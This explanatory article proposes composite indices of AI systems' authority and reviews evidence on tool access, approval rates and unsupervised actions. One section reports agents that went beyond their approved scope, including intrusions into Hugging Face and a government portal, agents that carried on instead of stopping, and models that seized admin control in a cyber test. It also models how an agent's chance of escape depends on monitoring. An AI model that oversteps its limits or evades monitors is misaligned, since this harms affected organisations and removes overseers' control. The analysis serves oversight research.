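# Composite indices of the real-world authority held by AI systems

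## What authority means for an AI system, and why it might be scored

An AI system's authority is what it can do in the world on someone's behalf, given its access, permissions, resources and supervision. Its capability is what it could do if someone gave it the means. Suppose a company uses the same language model in two departments. In the legal department, the model can only open and summarise contracts in a folder. In accounts, it can read invoices and pay suppliers from the company's bank account. The model has the same capability in both departments but more authority in accounts, where it can move money. A composite index would express each system's authority as a single number, which people could compare between systems and follow over time.

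The copy in accounts is an agent, meaning an AI system with tools that let it take actions. A tool, such as the bank's payment interface, is a function the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. A permission authorises the agent to use a tool or resource in a stated way, for example to pay known suppliers up to a limit. A deployment is one AI system in use in one setting, with its own permissions and supervision. Authority belongs to the deployment rather than to the model. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action*, a playbook for companies that adopt agents, likewise proposes an authorisation profile for each deployment, because many agents in one company may run on the same model.

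Autonomy, the degree to which a system acts without human direction or review, can vary while the range of permitted actions stays fixed. The World Economic Forum (2025) rates a robot vacuum cleaner as low in authority and medium in autonomy, whereas a personal digital assistant may reach sensitive data on several platforms and act on it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, illustrates the difference with software engineering agents. One agent searches and reads any file on its own initiative but can change nothing, while another can browse the web and rewrite files, but only with a person's approval at each step. IMDA calls the range of actions "action-space" and offers both "authority" and "capabilities" as other names for it, which is unfortunate because the accounts example depends on distinguishing authority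 from capabilities. Autonomy and authority still overlap, since an agent that needs a signature for every payment can do less than one that doesn't.

Some writers use "authority" more narrowly. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from an industry body for digital identity, Bucci and Lu define it as the legitimate right to act, so an agent that oversteps its permissions acts without authority. A court would want this definition, but it is too narrow for measuring what might happen. Bucci and Lu point out that where access controls are missing, systems act to the limits of what they can do.

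### What an agent may do, does and could reach

Authority can usefully be split into three kinds. Granted authority is what the agent's permissions allow, exercised authority is what it does in practice, and attainable authority is what it could reach by using or exceeding its permissions. Suppose the accounts agent may pay any invoice below $10,000 and may also correct suppliers' bank details. In an ordinary month, it pays forty invoices of a few hundred dollars each. But by changing the bank details, it could redirect the large payments that staff make by hand, even though nobody gave it permission to make a large payment.

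Computer security has a precise account of this gap. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, uses "permission" for what a program may do to the things it can access directly, and "authority" for all the effects it can cause, including effects through other programs. In the paper's example, Bob has no permission to read a password file, but he has authority to read it because Alice has permission and is willing to send him copies. Nobody can predict in general whether Bob will eventually get some other file, because that depends on how everyone between him and the file behaves. An analyst can still calculate a cautious bound, which gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Knowing more about how the intermediaries behave makes the bound tighter.

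Attainable authority is therefore only an upper limit, and it will often be a loose one for agents built on language models, because their behaviour is hard to specify in advance. Miller and Shapiro also consider only what programs can do within the rules of a system, but some AI agents have acted outside the rules of their systems. Exercised authority is fairly easy to count from logs, but it understates what an agent can do because it leaves out permissions the agent has not used.

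### Formal and real authority

Economists faced a similar problem in firms. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". They note that top executives often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions send up.

Their model has a boss and a subordinate who must choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates them. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss has learned, she picks her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate has learned, she accepts his proposal, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α*, above 0 and at most 1, stands for how closely their interests agree. With *g*(*E*) for the cost of her own investigation, her expected payoff is

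*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*).

The middle term, (1 − *E*)·*e*, is the probability that the subordinate has real authority while the boss keeps the formal right to overrule him. If the boss fully understands 20% of matters and the subordinate fully understands 90%, the subordinate effectively decides 72% of all matters.

*E* falls when a boss has more subordinates, because each gets less of her attention, and when decisions are urgent, because she has no time to investigate. It also falls as *e* and *α* rise, because checking a well-informed and well-aligned subordinate is seldom worth the effort. If that holds for AI systems, people will review better ones less, and those systems' real authority will grow without any change in their permissions. Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate arrangement, in which the subordinate goes ahead without approval and the boss can stop the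 project afterwards at some loss. She then steps in only to avoid a larger loss. A company that reads its agents' logs once a week has this arrangement, and how much control it keeps depends on how easily it can undo what the agents have done.

Recent work applies the distinction to AI. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system that proposes the menu of options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. Bucci and Lu hold that systems which only advise exercise no authority at all. That is right about formal authority, but it would assign a score of zero to a system whose recommendations are all approved unread. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a usable test, under which approval is substantive only when the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, request further checks, and override the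 recommendation. Otherwise, the checkpoint risks becoming ceremonial. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the counterpart of the overloaded boss, which is the question of how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

There is some evidence of how much formal and real control can differ. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, has a mode in which it asks the user to approve its commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This figure alone is weak evidence, since most of the commands are probably harmless. An experiment provides stronger evidence. Each of 1,053 paid testers met one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones, and 143 (13.6%) stopped it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more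 prompts. However, Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers were also not working on their own code, so developers with something to lose may do better. Users also reject 39% of Claude's plans, so review still seems to have some effect when the question deserves a person's attention.

The testers differ from the boss in the 1997 model, who accepts proposals she hasn't studied because accepting is better, on average, than doing nothing. Someone who approves a destructive command on the fiftieth prompt has stopped reading and isn't making that judgment. An agent can therefore have more real authority than its supervisors would knowingly give it, and an index that counted every approval prompt as supervision would miss this extra authority.

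### Context, affordances and permissions

The most developed framework for describing what surrounds a model, rather than what is in it, comes from *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) by Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation. It concerns loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. The playbook bases its framework on three factors outside the model. It describes capabilities as the more intuitive basis, but says researchers do not agree on which capabilities matter, what those consist of, or at what level they become dangerous.

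Deployment context is the combination of a use case and an environment. An army might use one AI system to transliterate archival documents and another in its targeting process. The two systems share an environment, but only the second context is high-stakes. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes only when a malfunction would do severe damage, and when complexity and short reaction times would let the malfunction cascade. They propose critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes contexts.

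Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as internet access, an email account, or the means to run code or prompt other AI systems. Permissions are its authorisations to use its capabilities through those affordances. A system that can read posts on a social media site but lacks permission to publish cannot post there, and neither can one that has permission but no connection to the site. This suggests that adding points for access to points for permission would mismeasure a system's authority.

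The resulting advice is to grant only the affordances a task needs, think through every action each one makes possible, and use permissions to restrict those that remain. A single permission can matter a great deal. A system that may run arbitrary code on a machine can do so without its user knowing, and a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can widen its own privileges. Stix and colleagues would refuse deployment in a few contexts, including direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards, so no score on another factor could reverse that decision.

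The framework also covers attainable authority. Apollo Research warns of a "state of vulnerability", in which a highly advanced system has acquired, or could independently acquire, enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities that one malfunction could lead to loss of control. It describes two routes to this state, which may combine: people deliberately give capable systems wide access in high-stakes settings, or the systems exploit weaknesses to extend their own access. The framework is less effective against the second route, and Apollo Research concedes that future systems may persuade people to loosen the limits or find ways around them.

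The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that draws on experts nominated by more than thirty countries, uses nearly the same factors but calls them criticality, access and permissions. Criticality is the importance of the systems an AI system interacts with, such as energy grids or financial systems. Examples of permissions include executing code, initiating financial transactions and opening accounts online. They note that a system with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities a customer service chatbot lacks, such as creating new computing resources or copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Charlotte Stix is in the report's writing group, so the agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation.

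Neither document turns its factors into a score or treats reversibility as a separate factor. IMDA does treat reversibility separately, explaining that an agent that schedules a meeting wrongly can reschedule it, but one that has emailed an outside party cannot take the message back.

### What an index would be for

A composite index is one number calculated from several components. Its makers measure each component, convert the measurements to a common scale, decide how much each should count, and combine them. Many ways of combining them let a high score on one component offset a low score on another, which is called compensation. No regulator or standards body appears to publish such an index for the authority of AI systems, so any formula for one is currently an illustration.

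The four components follow from the definition of authority. Breadth of access is the range of data, tools and systems an agent can read or change. The rate of unsupervised action is how often the agent's actions take effect before a human has reviewed them. Reversibility is how fully, cheaply and quickly someone can undo the effects, and it lowers the score because an agent whose actions are easy to undo has less authority. Controllable resources are the money, computing power, equipment, people and other agents that the agent can direct. The components leave out deployment context, so two agents with identical permissions, one in a hospital and one in a marketing firm, could get the same score. A reader would therefore need to know the setting as well as the score.

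One use for an authority score is to compare deployments. A company with two hundred agents and three auditors has to decide which deployments to audit first, so it needs to score them all on the same scale across departments. Granted authority is mostly enough for this, because the company can check it in its own settings.

A second use for a score is early warning, because economic statistics are slow to reflect what AI systems are doing. Bengio and colleagues cite studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI exposure or adoption and overall employment, although by mid-2025 some 46% of American workers were using general-purpose AI, up from 30% the previous December. Usage figures do not measure authority either. Users can loosen permissions while their number stays the same, and no employment survey would detect the change. Anthropic reports that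 by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

A warning of this kind has to be based on a total, which can rise while the average falls. For example, an economy might have 100 payment agents that can each spend $10,000 a day, and a year later have 5,000 that can each spend $1,000. Authority per agent would have fallen by 90%, but the amount that all agents together can spend in a day would have risen from $1 million to $5 million. An auditor comparing deployments would be right to report a decline, even though a central bank would see a fivefold rise.

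The third use is to set thresholds: above a certain score, a person must review the action, or the deployment may not go ahead. Dayos, a business automation company whose case IMDA describes, did this on a small scale for an agent that handles internal IT requests. Staff scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically review every step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, which make up 60% of the total, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. A single score averaged over the agent's entire workload would have been low, because most of the requests are trivial, and would have given staff no reason to keep the agent away from security changes.

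## Breadth of access

Breadth of access is how much an agent can read or change. Counting the agent's tools would be the easiest way to measure it, since the list is already in the agent's settings, but can rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose a company's sales agent has forty tools, each of which looks up one table in the customer database, while its office agent has only a web browser logged in as the office manager. The office agent has far more access despite having fewer tools, because it can use the browser to send the manager's email, edit the payroll, order supplies and approve expenses.

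The number of tools an agent has is an unreliable measure of its access, partly because developers package the same functions differently. One developer publishes a calendar tool that creates, edits and deletes events, and another publishes three tools that do one of these each, so the same access counts as one or as three. The larger problem is that some tools are much more general than others. A narrow-purpose tool works in one constrained setting, for example by looking up flights through an airline's own interface. A general-purpose tool, such as a browser or a tool that runs whatever code the agent writes, can do the work of thousands of narrow ones but is still listed in the settings as one tool.

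Counting what an agent can reach makes more sense than counting the tools it uses to get there. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) notes that ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with the right credentials. An agent with all three tools still reaches only one drive. Two agents with the same browser tool may also have very different access, because a browser's reach depends mostly on the accounts it is logged in to.

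The kind of access matters too. An agent that can read the payroll can leak it, while one that can edit the payroll can also leave people unpaid. Purely as an illustration, a company could list its systems and score each agent as

*breadth* = *R* + 3*W*,

where *R* is the number of systems the agent can only read and *W* the number it can change. The sales agent reads one database and scores 1. The office agent can change four systems and scores 12, which at least puts the two in the right order. The factor of three is arbitrary. So is the decision to treat the customer database as one system: if each of its forty tables counted separately, the sales agent would score 40 and the original mistake would return. The company therefore has to fix its list of systems before it scores anything, and keep to that list if it wants to follow the trend.

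A sum like this also misses how permissions combine. An agent that can both read medical records and send email can disclose every patient's history, while an agent with only one of those permissions cannot disclose any. Stein points out that an agent that browses the open web is more likely to come across text planted to manipulate it. Such text does more damage if the agent also has tools for acting on it.

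### Two measures from computer security

Security researchers had to weigh unequal kinds of access long before there were AI agents. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing, then at Carnegie Mellon University, developed a measure of a program's attack surface, which is the set of resources an attacker could use to cause damage. They sort these resources into methods (functions that an outsider can trigger), channels (such as network connections) and data items (such as files that an outsider can influence). Each resource contributes the ratio of the damage it could do to the effort an attacker would need to use it. The attack surface is a set of three sums:

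(Σ *damage*/*effort* over methods, Σ *damage*/*effort* over channels, Σ *damage*/*effort* over data items).

A method's damage figure reflects the privilege it runs with, and its effort figure reflects the access rights a caller must hold. Suppose, with made-up values, that full administrator privilege has a damage figure of 5. A method with that privilege adds 5 to the first sum if anyone can call it (an effort of 1), but only 1.25 if the caller must be an administrator (an effort of 4).

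This is a clear improvement on counting, because one powerful function open to strangers can outweigh several weak ones. It could be adapted to agents by reversing it to measure what an agent can do to the systems around it. But much of the effort would then be obtaining approvals, which a composite index already covers under its rate of unsupervised action, so the index would count them twice. Manadhata and Wing also end with three totals rather than one. If one program is more exposed through its methods and another through its channels, whoever compares them has to decide which matters more. Anyone designing a single breadth score would have to decide that in advance.

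Microsoft's Permission Creep Index was closer to a single score. Microsoft described it as an aggregated measure of the risk from unused or excessive permissions in a company's cloud accounts. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)*, the product that calculated it tracked virtual machines, access keys and scripts as well as people, so it already covered software that acts without a person at the keyboard. Microsoft's descriptions name the comparison behind the index, permissions granted against permissions used, rather than a formula. A bare version, again only an illustration, would be the unused share:

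*creep* = 1 − *used*/*granted*.

The score is the share of granted permissions that go unused. A script that uses 50 of its 1,000 permissions therefore scores 0.95, while an agent that uses all 20 of its permissions scores 0, even if one of them lets it pay any account in the world. The score is a good guide to which permissions an administrator can withdraw without disrupting anyone's work, but a poor guide to authority, because it measures the gap between granted and exercised authority. General-purpose tools would make it an even worse guide to authority. A browser might be a single permission that the agent uses every day, so it would never register as creep, even if the agent visited only two of the hundreds of sites it could log in to.

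The gap between the access an account has and the access it uses can be very large. In a report on cloud permissions, Microsoft found that accounts used less than 5% of the permissions granted to them, and that the most powerful administrator accounts used less than 2%. Estimating those accounts' access from their activity logs would have missed more than 95% of it.

Microsoft has since withdrawn the product, Entra Permissions Management. Dadzie (2025), in *Important change announcement*, gave 1 November 2025 as the final date of support, a month later than Microsoft first planned. Microsoft said it would keep supporting related permissions features in another product, Defender for Cloud.

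### The tools developers publish and people install

Both measures require access to companies' own settings, which no outsider has for the whole economy, so Stein looked at the public supply of tools instead. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. A developer who wants agents to use a calendar, for example, can publish an MCP server, a small program that bundles several tools. Stein gathered candidates from GitHub, where programmers share code, and from a registry called Smithery, then used a language model to discard those that weren't MCP servers. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

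The language model then classified each tool by its direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. The model also labelled each server as narrow- or general-purpose. For servers that appear in two large software registries, Stein could add download counts.

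| | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose (any of the above) | 14.3% | 45.4% |

About half of published tools can only read data, but most downloads are of tools that can take actions. General-purpose tools make up one in seven published tools but nearly half of downloads, so a simple count of tools is misleading for the whole ecosystem in the same way as for the two agents in the office.

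These averages understate the trend. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among tools published by registered companies. Stein attributes most of the shift to general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of their downloads were of tools that could act. By contrast, 95% of downloaded perception tools were narrow. People are therefore giving agents the power to act mostly in settings where the possible effects are hardest to list in advance. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of public tools also rose from about 4,900 to 177,000, and downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million.

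The figures Stein calls "usage" count server downloads, not tool calls. A download may be an installation on a new virtual machine that will exist for an hour, and the counts leave out servers that people reach remotely or copy from a private store. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers have download figures. Stein also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has eight action tools and two perception tools, each installation adds eight to the action count and two to the perception count, even if the agent only ever reads. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

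This defect matters less for breadth of access than it would for a study of behaviour. An agent may be able to use an installed tool even if it never does, so the rise to 65% is better evidence of granted authority than of exercised authority. The evidence is still imperfect because users can block an installed tool or require approval for each call.

The distinction between narrow and general matters most for breadth, but the study's labels for it are the least reliable. Six experts who checked these labels agreed only 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.3. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement.) Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning checked samples of the labels for perception, reasoning or action, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

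Stein also tried to measure how much was at stake in each tool's work. O\*NET, a database of occupations run by the US Department of Labor, asks workers how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's reputation or finances, and turns the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Stein matched tools to occupations and treated scores below 50 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high. Most action tools matched medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the exception, with more action tools than expected for a high-stakes field, including a growing number for making payments.

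This method can mislead because it rates the job and not the tool. Stein found that tools in high-stakes occupations usually handle the lesser tasks. Medical tools, for instance, process images but do not authorise prescriptions. A tool for formatting a surgeon's slides could therefore get the surgeon's score. Underrating a tool seems more worrying. A tool that manages access to a company's files may get a middling score from systems administration, even though a mistake with it could lock out the entire staff.

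*Automation’s Early Footprint* (2026), from the research arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere, appears to show much narrower access. Its dataset, collected in May 2026 from seven public directories, holds 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers, almost four times as many tools as Stein's. For each tool, Cohere found the closest work task in O\*NET and had a language model judge whether the tool performs that task from start to finish. Only 2.6% of the tools, or roughly 18,000, were judged to do so. Of 923 occupations, 419 had no agent tools.

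The two results are compatible, and most of the gap between 65% and 2.6% comes from two differences in method. Stein weights tools by downloads, whereas Cohere counts every published tool equally. Without the weighting, Stein's share of action tools is 36%. The rest of the gap comes mainly from what each counts. Stein includes any tool that can change something, while Cohere includes only tools that can complete a whole recorded task by themselves. A tool that edits one line of a file would therefore count only in Stein's share.

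Cohere's examination of the tools that failed supports this. It sorted them into 1,136 categories of work, 693 of which were fragments of familiar tasks. For example, O\*NET lists maintaining configuration control as a single task, and the dataset has dozens of tools for parts of it. An agent can call these tools one after another, so several tools that each fail Cohere's test may together do the whole task. A browser's click doesn't complete any occupation's task by itself, but the office agent edits the payroll by clicking. The 2.6% is therefore a reasonable floor for how much recorded work public tools perform singly, but not a ceiling on what agents can reach. Cohere also presents it as a floor, partly because companies keep many tools private.

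Neither dataset will get better at measuring access as agents improve. Stein concedes that data on tools cannot show what agents do with general-purpose ones, and that the method would stop being useful if agents built their own tools as they needed them. That may happen soon, since the share of new servers with signs of AI help in their code rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

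### Whether narrow access limits harm

The reason to measure breadth is the belief that narrower access is safer. The argument is that an agent can do harm only if it has the means, and its means come from what people grant it, so granting it little limits the harm. Apollo Research's advice to grant only the affordances a task needs depends on something like this argument.

The first premise is hard to dispute. An agent without tools can still tell a nurse the wrong dose, but the nurse has to administer it. The second premise looks much weaker after the events of 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer.

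Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, collected 22 documented incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 in which agents acted, or tried to act, outside the scope their operators had approved. The agents had some effect outside that scope in 20 of them. The largest incident involved OpenAI agents in an internal evaluation. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Independent investigators concluded that the agents knew this was out of scope. In another case, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June, which OpenAI detected almost eight weeks later, on 11 August.

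In thirteen of the incidents, the agent reportedly carried on instead of stopping or asking for help. Google's Gemini, however, stopped in all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon its task, but a fault in the test kept it going.

These cases can't be used to estimate how often agents exceed their remit, because people write incident reports after something has gone wrong, and nobody has counted the uneventful runs. Nearly all of the incidents occurred in tests or training, and only one in ordinary deployment. The cases do show that an agent can reach much more than its approved scope.

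Whether the incidents refute the second premise depends on what "grant" means. In 19 of the 22, Bouke found an open connection to the outside from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. If a grant is whatever the environment actually allows, these agents mostly stayed within theirs and the incidents don't refute the premise, but the operators did not know how large the grant was. If a grant is what the operators intended, or would have written on a form, the premise is false. An index would normally use the second meaning, since its makers would read an agent's permissions from its settings.

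A test that AISI published in December 2026 weakens one possible defence of the argument, that the operators should simply have closed the connection. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models began with a connection to the network but no account on the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of its research division. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded without human help in every completed run. For GPT-6.2 Astra that meant all 12, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

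*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. The network's machines had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to alarms. One standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the software had no updates from September 2026 onwards. Unlike most companies' networks today, the network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Most important for the argument about grants, an error in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so even here they were given part of their access by accident.

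The test therefore doesn't show that these models could break into every company's network. AISI also told them to break in, so this is evidence of what they can do but doesn't show whether they would do it unasked. Neither point easily explains why GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, made no progress on the same network while the newer ones took control of the research division. A score based on granted access would have been the same for all three models.

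### What limits still achieve

The best reply on behalf of narrow access gives up the claim that it sets a ceiling on harm. Limits may still make harm more expensive and easier to notice. Bouke offers a way to make this precise, by splitting the chance *e* that an agent gets out of scope on a given attempt into two factors:

*e* = *a·b*,

where *a* is the chance that the agent makes such an attempt and *b* is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. Training works mainly on *a*, and narrow access mainly on *b*. The few studies that record both suggest that *b* is worth reducing. In one that Bouke cites, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. In another, 23 of 25 runs included an attempt, but only 3 succeeded.

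An agent can try again, however. If it neither finishes its task nor gives up, the chance that it gets out within *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*K*, which approaches certainty as *K* grows, however small *e* is. Narrow access by itself only buys time. The picture changes if somebody is watching. Suppose that on each attempt there is also a chance *d* that a monitor ends the run. Over unlimited attempts, the agent's chance of getting out is then

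*e*/(*e* + *d*).

In a hypothetical example, *a* is 10% and *d* is 2%. With wide access and a *b* of 50%, *e* is 5% and the agent has a 71% chance of eventually getting out. With narrow access and a *b* of 5%, *e* is 0.5% and the chance falls to 20%, because the agent needs more attempts and the monitor has another chance to catch it on each one.

The formula assumes constant chances, but a capable agent might well change them by learning from its failures or concealing its attempts. If ten copies of the narrow agent run independently, the probability that at least one gets out rises to 89%, unless the operator halts them all after catching one. OpenAI took eight weeks to detect the Australian intrusion, which suggests that *d* can be low even at a company with strong reasons to watch.

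In AISI's test, a median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, Zorz reports, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. Both sums are discouragingly small for control of part of a company's network. The test provides little evidence about visibility because no one was there to respond to the alarms, so it is unclear whether a security team would have noticed something in 15 hours.

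Evidence from real attacks offers more support for access limits. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. But the agency found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and it maintained that established security practices still work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI has mainly reduced the margin for error of organisations that neglect those practices. These attackers were people using AI tools, often with cheap open models, so the finding may not apply to the strongest agents.

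Limits on access are therefore worth having, and a measure of breadth is worth including in an index, provided that its makers don't rely on the permission settings alone. They would also need to test what the agent's environment actually allows, and repeat the test whenever a company replaces the model, even if the permissions stay the same.

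## How often an AI system acts without supervision

Two agents with identical access can still differ in how much they do before anyone has looked at it. The rate of unsupervised action counts such actions per hour:

*U* = *n*(1 − *r*),

where *n* is the number of actions the agent takes in an hour and *r* is the share that a human reviews first. If the accounts agent makes 40 payments an hour and a clerk checks 30 of them before the money leaves, *r* is 75% and *U* is 10.

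Most published statistics about agents don't measure how often they act without supervision. Running time is how long an agent works before it stops, and an agent that is waiting for a slow program can run for 45 minutes while doing almost nothing. Task length usually means how long the work would take a person. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May 2026 about a quarter of sampled individual users of Codex, its coding agent, had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. That doesn't show whether anyone approved the agent's steps. Claude Code's 97% approval rate doesn't show this either, because it covers only the actions the agent asked permission for. If an agent asks permission for one action in a hundred and always gets it, its approval rate is 100% even though 99% of its actions are unsupervised.

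The number of actions an AI system takes without supervision depends on what counts as one action. An agent that writes and runs a script to delete 500 files could be counted as taking one action or 500. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises any code the script contains. Logs usually record commands, so commands are the practical unit, but counting them will understate the activity of agents that write their own scripts.

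The hours also need a definition, because one person can run many agents at once. By June 2026, the heaviest 1% of Codex users inside OpenAI regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. If each agent took ten unsupervised actions an hour, one such employee's agents would take more than 600 a day, although each agent's hourly rate would be low. A company that wants a total should therefore add up the actions of all its agents in each clock hour.

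### Approval, monitoring and later review

People can supervise an agent before, during or after its work. With approval beforehand, the agent waits for permission to act, so the reviewer can block any mistake they notice. With live monitoring, the agent acts while someone watches and can interrupt it. That person may be too late to stop the first wrong action but can still prevent the next. With review afterwards, someone reads the log or the finished work and repairs what they can.

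Only approval beforehand lowers *U*. Later review doesn't, because it helps only to the extent that the damage can be undone, and a composite index already scores that under reversibility.

Much of the supervision of coding agents seems to happen after the agent has finished its work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers talked most about reviewing finished code. They rarely watched an agent live, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They also put effort into restricting what the agent could do and drafting a plan with it before it started.

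Those interviews took place in July and August 2025. A year later, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of these, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Habits may have changed as agents took on longer tasks, or people may describe themselves as more watchful than they are. Only 20% said they log or audit what their agents do.

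Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written changes that established software projects accepted in May and June 2026, and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer. The share ranged from 12.5% for Cursor's agent to 66.7% for Claude Code. The study did not count the author of a change as a reviewer, so developers may have carefully read some of the changes counted as unreviewed before submitting them.

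### Anthropic's study of real use

Much of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on two sources. The first is Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build agents on its models. The API covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic sees only individual tool calls (single uses of a tool) and cannot join them into sessions. The second is Claude Code. Anthropic can follow whole sessions there, but people use it overwhelmingly for software.

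Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API and had Claude judge each one from its context. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible.

Using 73% as *r* would probably overstate supervision. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgments by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For instance, an agent that moderates users' messages processes human writing without a human directing it. Anthropic therefore treats the figure as an upper bound. Being involved "in some way" is also a weaker condition than reviewing an action before it takes effect, and someone who typed an instruction and then left might meet it. Human involvement could still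 exceed 73%, because a customer's staff may check the agent's output where Anthropic can't see them, but probably not by much.

Human involvement also fell with task complexity, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. An average *r* therefore overstates supervision on complex tasks, where the agent has the most to decide.

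Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the very longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Turn length shows how long people leave the agent alone but not how much it does in that time. Companies can calculate turns themselves from the usage data that Claude Code produces, as Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* does.

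Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

### Figures since February

Claude Code asked for approval by default when Anthropic collected those figures, but for most customers it no longer does. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default on its individual and team plans. A separate model now allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks the rest. By then, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

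OpenAI had already built something similar for Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can edit certain files but cannot reach the internet. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720, which would previously have waited for a person. It approved 713 and denied seven, and only three of the denials ended with a question to the user.

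Under the definition above, the change raised the number of unsupervised actions by 8%, from 9,280 to 9,993. Outside the sandbox, where the agent can do the most damage, the number rose from zero to 713 because people now let almost all of its actions there run without approval. A company should therefore calculate *U* separately for actions that leave the sandbox.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has also made automated review the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user even once.

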